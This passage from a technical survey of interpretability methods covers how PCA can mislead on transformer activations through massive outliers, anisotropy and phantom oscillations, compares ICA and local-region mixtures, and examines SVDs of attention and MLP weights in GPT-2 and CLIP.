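The exception is the simple multiple-choice task, where PCA sometimes does worse than swapping the entire vector. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the cause is too little data, since this task has only about 100 training examples. With so few examples, most of the residual stream's dimensions have no measured variance, and the components PCA does find are noisy. These results are averages across layers. At its best layer, PCA scored 96 on this task for Gemma and 76 for Qwen.

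Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither PCA nor sparse autoencoders generally improve on a layer's ordinary coordinates. DAS usually beats all three on average, which suggests that better directions exist but that variance alone doesn't reveal them. Other unsupervised methods may come closer to finding them. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes one that divides activation space into regions with their own local directions, and it scored higher than PCA on the simple multiple-choice task for Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that entries using nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements on the same benchmark, so some of these variables may not correspond to any fixed set of directions.

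## When activation variance misleads

PCA ranks directions by variance, and in a transformer much of the variance can come from a few tokens with enormous activations. These activations carry little information about the text, but they can determine the leading components even when the activation matrix is otherwise well chosen.

### A large mean and a few enormous values

A transformer's activations usually lie well away from the origin, so even vectors from unrelated texts point in much the same direction. Researchers call this *anisotropy* and often measure it by the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations. If the activations are not centred, the leading singular direction can mostly reflect their mean. This happens, for example, when the mean has a length of 10 and no direction has a variance above 4. Subtracting the column means removes this effect.

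Centring helps much less with outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of activations that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2 7B they appear in just two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly constant whatever the input, but they still matter to the model, which uses them as a kind of built-in bias. Attention also concentrates on the tokens that have them.

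Such values can dominate PCA even when they are rare. Suppose one token in every thousand has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and all other tokens have a value near zero there. That coordinate has a mean of only 1, so centring changes almost nothing, and a variance of about 999. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 0.1 each, or about 410 in total, that one coordinate accounts for 71% of the variance. The first component then mainly separates one token in a thousand from the rest.

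Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the input to one MLP controls whether a token acquires these values. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the MLP's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation. In such a model, the leading principal component could reflect those columns more than the data set.

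Dropping the first token of every text doesn't always remove the outlier. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral 7B's massive activation falls on the special token that marks the start of a sequence if the text begins with one, and otherwise on the first full stop. It is safer to plot the lengths of all the rows and look at the ones that stand out. The number format used to store activations is also worth checking. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma 3's activations can exceed the largest value that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, roughly 65,500, and become infinite.

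Another option is *row normalisation*, which divides each activation by its length so that an extreme token counts no more than any other. In the example above, this reduces that token's share of the variance from 71% to roughly 0.1%. Normalising also discards any information in the lengths.

### Ten languages and two components

Activation variance can be so concentrated that the leading components miss a property the model represents very clearly. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) showed this for the language a text is written in. The study covered 21 base models from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3), ranging from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The inputs were 1,012 sentences, each in the same ten languages.

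They measured anisotropy at every layer by the average cosine similarity over 5,000 random pairs of activations, and by the number of principal components needed to reach 98% of the variance after centring, with a minimum of two. They then trained separate linear probes to identify the language from the full activation, from those components alone, and from the remaining components alone. Chance accuracy was 10%.

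| Model | Width | Mean cosine | Components for 98% | Language probe on those components, middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | Near chance |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | Near chance |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | Near chance |
| BLOOM 560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 | Falls to 77% at its lowest |
| XGLM 4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | About the same as the full activation |
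| OPT 6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | About the same as the full activation |

The probe on the full activation identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters, the leading components held 98% of the variance, but a probe on them was only close to 10% accurate. A probe on the remaining 2% of the variance was between 96% and 99% accurate. In SmolLM3, this pattern held from layer 1 to layer 28 of 36. In OPT and XGLM, by contrast, probes on the high-variance components identified the language and probes on the remainder did poorly.

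The size of the "high-variance" part probably explains some of the contrast between families. In OPT 6.7B it contains 85% of all dimensions, so it is unsurprising that language information is found there. In Qwen3 8B it contains only two of 4,096 dimensions, and a probe would struggle to tell ten languages apart in almost any plane. Accuracy near 10% is still striking, because it means that the two directions with nearly all the variance contain almost no trace of the language. The cosine measure can't detect this problem by itself. OPT and Qwen3 both have a mean cosine of 0.99, but in OPT the similarity seems to come mostly from a shared mean, which centring removes.

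Holmström and colleagues do not identify the cause of the collapse. Massive activations are a plausible cause, since a few extreme tokens would create a dominant direction unrelated to language.

The collapse had already made a published measure of how much a model's languages share their representations misleading. The measure keeps the components that cover 98% of the variance, fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens, and reports the fraction of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. Qwen3 8B scored 0.90, which seems to indicate extensive sharing, but a retained plane with no information about language would also give about 0.90, because only about one token in ten would fit its own language's Gaussian best. XGLM 4.5B scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT 6.7B, although XGLM was much better at applying what it learned in English to other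 languages (an average score of 0.55 against 0.41).

A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full activation space avoided this failure. Across the 21 models, its rank correlation with cross-language performance was 0.90, compared with 0.52 for the PCA-based measure. The models came from only five families, so the exact figures are uncertain. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the mean cosine and the number of components alongside any such score. Repeating the analysis with the leading components removed is also sensible. Holmström and colleagues add that anisotropy is not a defect in the models, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and also performed best across languages.

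### Waves without an oscillation

Activation variance can also mislead when the rows have a natural order and neighbouring rows are similar, as with checkpoints of a model during training or successive positions in a text. When plotted in order, the leading components often trace smooth waves. The similarity between neighbouring rows can produce these waves, so they don't by themselves show that the network goes through cycles or phases.

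Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk gives the same picture. Let row $x_t$ be the sum of $t$ independent random steps, each of length one. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost at right angles to each other. The dot product of $x_s$ and $x_t$ is then close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. The table of dot products is therefore the same for every such walk, and it determines how the rows are positioned along the principal components. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ and that component's share of the variance are

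$$\text{position} \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{share} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

A random walk through thousands of dimensions traces half a cosine wave along its first principal component, which accounts for 61% of the variance. It traces a full wave along the second, which accounts for another 15%. The walk therefore looks low-dimensional and orderly. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, with its turning point exactly halfway through the walk. Other pairs of components give more complicated Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

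Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of *training trajectories*, which researchers make by applying PCA to all of a network's parameters at successive training steps. Over 150,000 steps, the trajectory of the image classifier ResNet-50 resembled a random walk with a strong drift, a steady movement in one direction. The drift dominated the first component, and the later components looked like those of a walk without drift. The trajectory of a linear classifier trained on small images more closely resembled a random walk with a constant pull towards a central point. Such a walk behaves at first like one without the pull, but once the pull balances the random steps, the variance spreads more evenly over the components and the waves become noisy.

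In a 2023 paper about neuroscience data, Maxwell Shinn named these patterns "phantom oscillations" and traced them to smoothness and to shifts. To see how shifts produce them, suppose the columns of a matrix are positions along a line, and each row contains a single bump somewhere on that line. No row oscillates, but if the bump is equally likely to be anywhere, the covariance between two columns depends only on the distance between them. The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are sine and cosine waves, apart from effects at the ends. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, reached a similar result in physics. For data on a grid with no preferred position, the components correspond to the grid's possible waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, argue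 more generally that PCA optimises a particular statistical property of the data, and that the simple pattern it produces may not be the right explanation.

The risk is small for most activation matrices from language models, because they contain tokens from thousands of unrelated documents. It is greater when a researcher follows one long text token by token, averages the activations at each position in the context, or tracks a model's activations across checkpoints. Position averages that change gradually, for example, could produce a half wave and a full wave even if the model has no periodic code for position.

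Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal the artefact, because a second random walk gives the same waves. Changing the length of the window is a better test. A phantom wave always fits the window, so analysing only the first half of the rows halves its period, but a real oscillation keeps its period. The parabola's turning point also moves to the middle of the new window. Another test is to shuffle the differences between successive rows, add them up again and repeat the PCA. If the curves look the same, the original order of the steps wasn't responsible for them. A network that learns in stages may also follow a curved path, but the curve alone isn't evidence of stages.

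### Three features in a plane

Even with no outliers and no smooth order, PCA can fail because variance doesn't contain enough information. The pentagon of five features was one example, and three features are enough to work through by hand. Give them the directions

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

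which are 120 degrees apart. If the features vary independently, each with variance $s^2$, the covariance of the activations is

$$C = s^2\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + w_3w_3^\top\right) = \tfrac32\, s^2 \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is $1.5\,s^2$ in every direction, so any two perpendicular directions are valid principal components. In a real sample, random fluctuations would determine which pair PCA returns.

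Unequal variances break the tie, but a component can still fail to match any feature. If the first feature has a variance of 4 and the others have a variance of 1, the covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(4.5,\ 1.5)$. The first component now matches $w_1$, but the second is $(0,1)$, which isn't the direction of any feature. An activation's position along the second component is proportional to the amount of the second feature minus the amount of the third. A researcher who read the examples at both extremes would find the second feature at one and the third at the other, and might conclude that the model represents them as opposites.

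### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. It first applies *whitening*, which rotates and rescales the centred activations so that their variance is one in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then finds the rotation that makes the coordinates along each axis as non-Gaussian as possible. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is *excess kurtosis*, which is zero for a Gaussian and large for a feature that is absent from most tokens and strong on a few.

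If two perpendicular features are rarely active and have equal variance, PCA cannot distinguish their directions from others in the same plane. ICA can find both because excess kurtosis is twice as large along each feature as along the diagonals between them.

ICA also fails to recover the three features above. If they have the same distribution, the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction, exactly half that of a single feature. Skewness does distinguish the feature directions, because for features that are usually zero and otherwise positive, the data are most strongly skewed towards positive values along $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. But no measure of shape would let ICA recover all three, because it returns at most two components in a plane, and they must be at right angles after whitening. It can therefore recover at most one of the three features.

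ICA may still be useful if a layer has many prominent features that don't overlap much. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied it to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The outliers described earlier also hindered convergence here. On raw activations, the algorithm met the usual strict standard for convergence in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Row normalisation raised this to 8, and accepting layers where 95% of the components had converged raised it to 10.

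To see whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each model. Annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127. For each of those 127, a second expert wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that shouldn't. The tests supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other 6. A GPT-2 component labeled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence about leaving before dinner. Testing labels with contrasting prompts is much stronger evidence than reading the top examples, although the second expert already knew the proposed labels. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show that PCA components are harder to interpret.

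The direct comparison of ICA with PCA comes from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The relevant test picks the few components that best separate texts with and without some property, such as news about world affairs, and trains a probe on those alone. ICA consistently did better than PCA across eight data sets, and about as well as public sparse autoencoders. When ICA keeps every dimension, its components span the same space as PCA's, so a linear probe trained on all of them would have the same information either way. ICA does better on this test because it puts more of the relevant information into a few components.

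Searching for extreme distributions also favours components that need little preceding text to activate. Liu and Han found that the more non-Gaussian a component is, the less text it tends to need (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Many of the most non-Gaussian components respond to a single word or short phrase, which makes them easy to label. Features that depend on a longer passage may be harder for ICA to isolate.

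### Mixtures of local regions

PCA and ICA both use one set of directions for the whole activation space. The region-based method in *From Directions to Regions* avoids this by fitting a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers. An activation in region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + L_k z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $L_k$ are its local directions, $z$ is the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. This is roughly like running a small PCA within each region, except that the algorithm learns the regions and their directions together.

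The three-feature example suggests that this should work when few features are active at once. If each feature is active on 5% of tokens, about 95% of the tokens with any active feature have only one. The activations then lie mostly at the origin or along three rays, and a mixture could assign a region to each ray. If many features are active at once, as probably happens in a language model, the regions have to represent combinations of features, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

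Shafran, Geva and their co-authors trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, on 100 million activations from each of several layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words like "Museum" and "Institute", while one of the local directions promotes "League" and "Hockey".

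They evaluated the method on MIB's swapping tests, again with a trained mask. The scores for the other methods come from Mueller and colleagues but differ from the layer averages given earlier, so it is best to compare them only with each other.

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Local regions | Ordinary coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent of a city | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
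| Gemma 2 2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple-choice position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent of a city | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

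On the facts about cities, local regions beat PCA by 7 to 16 points and came close to DAS. On the multiple-choice task, they did slightly better than PCA for Gemma and slightly worse for Llama. A follow-up test on Gemma helps explain the difference. When the mask could select only the centres of the regions, the city scores hardly changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. Facts about a city seem to depend mainly on which region an activation is in, while the position of an answer depends on variation within a region.

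The same study also compared how much of each decomposition people could understand, weighting every part by its length. Local regions scored 0.96 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.29. This gap probably overstates the advantage of local regions. A mixture decomposition has only two main parts, the centre and the local offset, and every centre includes the mean activation that all regions share, so a long centre with a sensible label is enough for a high score. The study also used different criteria for the two methods. Annotators judged whether the local offset placed an activation among similar examples, whereas a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the autoencoder's features fitted the text.

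The method assumes that every region is Gaussian and has exactly ten local directions, and that the noise level in each coordinate is the same across regions. A concept can also span several regions. In a sample from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61% of regions had at least one of their three nearest neighbours on the same theme. The mixture has the same ambiguity as PCA with tied variances, because rotating the columns of $L_k$ leaves the region's covariance $L_kL_k^\top + \Psi$ unchanged, where $\Psi$ is the covariance of the noise. The data therefore determine the local subspace but not the directions within it. The "League" and "Hockey" direction may describe a real pattern, but a second training run could return a rotated set of directions with different labels and fit the activations equally well.

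## Decomposing the weights that write to the residual stream

The SVD of a weight matrix needs no data, and each of its components pairs a read direction with a write direction. A principal component shows only a direction along which activations vary.

For an attention head, substituting the SVD of the OV matrix into the formula for the head's output gives

$$h_i = \sum_k \sigma_k \Big( \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_k \cdot x_j \Big)\, u_k .$$

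The bracket is a single number, the attention-weighted average of how much of the read direction $v_k$ the attended tokens contain. The weights determine $v_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $u_k$, but the bracket depends on the text. A pair with a large singular value may therefore write very little, or write the same amount regardless of the text.

### Why the value and output matrices go together

A model stores a head's value and output matrices separately. The value matrix compresses the stream into the head's own small space, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, and the output matrix expands the result again. Nothing outside the head depends on the coordinates of that small space. For any invertible matrix $M$,

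$$W_O W_V = (W_O M^{-1})(M W_V),$$

so a model with the two new matrices behaves exactly like the old one.

Suppose $W_V = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $W_O = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, so the OV matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(6, 1)$. With $M = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, the value matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.2, 1)$ and the output matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(30, 1)$. The leading read direction of the value matrix switches from the first coordinate to the second, although the product is still $\mathrm{diag}(6, 1)$.

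Other choices of $M$ change the directions as well as their order. If $W_V$ has full rank, $M W_V$ can be any matrix with the same row space, so any perpendicular set of directions in that space could be its singular vectors. The value matrix alone therefore determines only the subspace that the head reads from, and the output matrix alone only the subspace it writes to. Only their product determines which read direction leads to which write direction, and how strongly.

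### The nonlinearity inside an MLP

An MLP has no such product because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices. The SVD of the input matrix pairs read directions in the stream with patterns across the neurons, and the SVD of the output matrix pairs other neuron patterns with write directions. The nonlinear function doesn't preserve these patterns.

We can see this with two neurons. Let the function be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the input matrix's two write directions be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, ignoring their lengths. ReLU leaves a signal of $(1, 1)$ unchanged but turns the opposite signal, $(-1, -1)$, into zero. It turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, an equal mixture of the two directions. If both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are present, the neurons receive $(2, 0)$ and output $(2, 0)$, whereas the separate outputs add up to $(2, 1)$. The function therefore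 mixes the singular directions, and how it mixes them depends on what else is active. It can change the size of a signal confined to one neuron, but the signal stays on that neuron.

This complicates the idea behind Xue and Andrzejak's paper. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) calls each singular pair of an MLP matrix a *detector–effector unit*, in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how much of the other the layer produces. This is accurate for either matrix alone, but a detector in the output matrix responds to a pattern of neurons, and finding which texts produce that pattern means working back through the nonlinear function. The paper uses a second method, Subspace Contribution Analysis, to measure how much each unit contributes directly to the model's predictions. The paper reports that its approach finds the dominant pathways in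 GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The approach needs no training, but measuring the contributions still requires inputs.

The nonlinearity also gives some reason to keep neurons as the units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders. Singular directions may still be useful, but this result weakens the argument that researchers need them because neurons are uninterpretable.

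*Bilinear MLPs* avoid the problem by changing the architecture. Each neuron computes two linear functions of the stream and multiplies them, with no other nonlinearity. If neuron $a$ computes $(w_a \cdot x)(z_a \cdot x)$ and writes an amount $c_a$ along some output direction for each unit of activation, the layer's total output along that direction is

$$\sum_a c_a (w_a \cdot x)(z_a \cdot x) = x^\top B x, \qquad B = \tfrac12 \sum_a c_a \left(w_a z_a^\top + z_a w_a^\top\right).$$

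The matrix $B$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output equals $\sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot x)^2$. For example, a neuron that multiplies the first two coordinates has eigenvectors along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the weighted squares sum to exactly $x_1 x_2$. The weights therefore show which input directions raise or lower a chosen output, and by how much, across the whole layer. But the model has to be trained this way. Many current language models use a similar *gated* MLP, but it applies a nonlinear function to one of the two factors before multiplying, so the calculation no longer works.

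### Labelling directions with tokens

Using weight SVDs to interpret language models goes back to *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) had already applied the idea to image networks. Millidge and Black decomposed the OV matrices and both MLP matrices of GPT-2 models, projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary, and read the highest-scoring tokens.

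The projection only works for vectors as wide as the residual stream. In an MLP, these are the read directions of the input matrix and the write directions of the output matrix. In an OV matrix, both the read and write directions have the right width. The post generally uses the right singular vectors, which are write directions if inputs are row vectors, as they are in most GPT-2 code. The unembedding matrix can also label read directions in GPT-2 because the same matrix embeds the input tokens. For a read direction, the list shows which token embeddings the direction responds to most.

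Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In head 10 of layer 22 in GPT-2 Medium, the second direction was about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals, newspapers and reading, and the seventh about social media. The two signs of a direction often covered different aspects of a topic, and in head 3 of the same layer they included a pair of opposites, fire and ice. Other heads were much less clear. In head 2 of layer 22, some directions matched punctuation patterns and others had no apparent theme. The method also had little success with QK matrices. Random Gaussian matrices gave no coherent lists.

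The first direction was usually the least informative, with common words at one end and rare words at the other. Brown, who co-wrote the image study, commented that the top direction was systematically less interpretable there too. In VGG-16, an image classifier, it tended to respond to a texture that many classes share, such as fur or hair. The strongest component of a weight matrix may therefore do something too general to have a specific label.

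To count the interpretable directions, Millidge and Black labelled 40 directions by hand in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLP input matrices, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and rejected lists that clearly mixed several themes. The proportion of interpretable directions was higher in deeper layers. Within a layer, it was low for the first direction, higher for the next ones, and lower again further down the spectrum.

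For a larger survey, Millidge and Black asked GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, then used a second prompt to check the labels. The proportion of interpretable directions rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. It stayed at about 70–80% from the first direction to the thirtieth, which they call a major inconsistency with the hand labels. A worked example in their prompt may explain part of the difference. It gave "prepositions" as the correct label for a list of very common words and punctuation marks. The first direction in a layer tends to produce such a list, which the human labellers had counted as uninterpretable.

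### Labelling directions with concepts

Token lists don't suit a model that processes images, and the nearest word may capture only part of a direction. Gentile and colleagues addressed both problems in CLIP. They took the write directions of the heads in the last four layers of a 24-layer image encoder and used CLIP's final projection to map them into the space shared by images and text. They could then compare each direction with CLIP's embeddings of phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of concepts.

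Their algorithm describes a direction as a weighted sum of a few phrase embeddings, with all weights positive. It starts with the phrase whose embedding is closest to the direction, then repeatedly adds one that matches the remainder and also resembles the phrases already chosen, until it has, say, five. The top direction of one head in the last layer gave "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. Another head's top direction gave "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", which have little in common apart from the number two, a connection that a list of nearest neighbours might not have shown.

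Gentile and colleagues compared the algorithm with two simpler ones. One took the phrases nearest to each direction, which gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, and the other matched only the remainder, which gave good reconstructions from unrelated phrases. Their method did reasonably well on both coherence and reconstruction, although its coherence scores are high partly because it rewards similar phrases. In a more independent test, they replaced the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions and found that CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before. They also retrieved the images that best matched each direction from a collection of about 12 million, and used a vision-language model to check them against the labels. By this measure, the images generally fitted the labels, especially in the last layer.

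Labeling the directions requires no images, but it does require a list of concepts and a text encoder that maps text into the same space as images. A direction can only receive a label that the list can express. An ordinary language model has no second encoder to supply such labels.

### What a readable label shows

Readers raised two useful objections to the post on GPT-2. The first was that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The post's plot of an OV spectrum looked nearly flat until it fell to zero after the 64th value. A commenter pointed out that if the spectrum is that flat, the matrix determines the space the head writes to but barely determines the directions within it.

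The authors replied that the plot was misleading because the drop after the 64th value stretched the vertical axis so much that the rest looked level. Replotted without it, the values decreased roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was especially close to its neighbour. This answers the objection better for the leading directions than for the later ones, because how far noise of a given size can rotate a vector depends on the absolute gap between neighbouring values. If 64 values fall from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, each is about 4% smaller than the one before, so the gap is about 0.4 at the top of the spectrum and only 0.03 at the bottom.

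The other objection was that coherent word lists don't require a neural network. In latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, researchers count how often each word occurs in each document, apply the SVD to the table of counts and often get readable topics, sometimes with opposites at the two ends of one dimension. The commenter thought this could mean either that readable dimensions are weak evidence that a model processes meaning, or that much of what people call semantic processing consists of simple statistical associations. They suggested that the broad clusters in GPT-2's early layers might correspond to such associations, while later layers might contain relationships that word counts don't show as directly.

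The random-matrix control doesn't settle this. It shows that arbitrary directions don't produce themes when projected, but another commenter noted that the first principal components of GPT-2's token embeddings are also readable. A head whose singular vectors merely lay close to those components would also produce coherent lists. A stricter test would compare the heads with random matrices that share the embeddings' covariance.

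Despite both objections, the labels can still help find candidate directions. Millidge and Black built a search tool on them that embeds a few query words and returns the singular vectors most similar to that embedding. Queries about fire returned the fire direction, along with directions for ice and rain. But even when they used a direction's own top tokens as the query, the cosine similarity with that direction was only about 0.5, so a short list of words captured roughly a quarter of its squared length.

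### When the labels predict an effect

If a label based on vocabulary projection is accurate, adding the direction to the stream should raise the scores of the listed tokens. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took write directions from the matrices that write to the stream, multiplied each direction by two and added it to the stream during runs on up to eight short texts, then measured how the model's scores changed at the last token. The table shows the average rank correlation between the measured changes and those the projection predicted.

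| Layers | MLP output matrix | Attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the last layer, the projection predicts the effect of an MLP's write directions well because almost nothing comes after that layer. In the first six layers, it predicts their effect very poorly, presumably because later layers process them in ways the projection doesn't account for.

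This offers another explanation for why interpretability increased with depth in GPT-2. Millidge and Black suggested that later layers work with more meaningful categories. Early layers may also have meaningful write directions, but in a form that the output matrix can't translate into tokens. The two explanations are compatible, and token lists alone can't distinguish them.

### Removing a direction

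Subtracting $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ from the matrix deletes one singular component and leaves the others unchanged. Millidge and Black removed the fire direction from head 3 of layer 22 in GPT-2 Medium and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Removing this direction lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing other directions did, and removing the ice direction raised it. The edits had specific effects, but a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behavior, which Millidge and Black attribute to similar processing in many other layers.

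Gentile and colleagues edited many directions at once in CLIP, using a language model to judge which concept labels were relevant to a task. In the Waterbirds data set, many birds are photographed against the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land, and CLIP makes mistakes because it relies on the background. Setting the singular values of all background directions to zero raised its accuracy considerably. For three other data sets, they scaled each singular value up or down according to how similar its label was to the class names.

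| Test (accuracy, %) | Original CLIP | Edited | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all images | 73.5 | 82.7 | 72.0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 70.6 | 45.1 |
| Flowers | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 50.9 | 49.9 |

The Waterbirds result is the study's best evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. The researchers chose the directions without looking at the test images, and removing the same number of random directions made CLIP slightly worse. Removing entire heads, chosen with the activation-based method TextSpan, gave 81.8% accuracy overall and 68.0% on the worst group. That achieved most of the benefit, although removing individual directions within heads did slightly better.

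The gains on the other three data sets were at most one point. An attempt to suppress nudity and violence hardly worked. The test measured how often the safe version of an item appeared among the top ten search results. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe image queries. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Concepts like violence may involve more of the network than the heads in its last few layers.

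The same decomposition can show what training changes. After fine-tuning CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, Gentile and colleagues found that the write directions of its heads had barely changed. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and decomposed the difference. Most of its singular vectors had labels from the fine-tuning domain, such as "camelia flower" or "english bulldog". An SVD of the fine-tuned weights alone would have shown little of this, because the original directions are much stronger.

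### Which directions a task uses

The CLIP edits used labels to choose directions, whereas *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) used the model's behaviour. It decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, after adding the biases to each matrix as an extra row. Training adjusted a mask value between 0 and 1 for each singular component while the weights stayed fixed. The training objective penalised the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, as well as the total size of the mask.

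When a mask turns off a component of an OV or MLP matrix, the method replaces the component's activations with those from a second prompt, which is almost identical to the first but has a different correct answer. For QK matrices, the method removes the component.

The three tasks were naming the recipient in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", completing a year so that it falls after an earlier one, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. The last column shows how often the masked model's answer matched the original model's.

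| Task | Components masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Most of the masked components still run, on nearly the same sentence, so they can supply everything the two prompts have in common, including the grammar and the fact that a name or pronoun should come next. The remaining components carry the difference between the prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that a task needs only 3–9% of the directions. The low match on the year task is less serious than it looks, since several years are usually correct.

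The pronoun task shows how far the weights and the data can diverge. Each row below is one component of an OV matrix. The two middle columns give the average amount of that component's read direction in the attended tokens, which is the bracketed term in the formula at the start of this section.

| Component | Top tokens | Singular value | "He" prompts | "She" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
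| Layer 9, head 7, second | his, he, himself | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 8, seventh | his, him, he | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9, first | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
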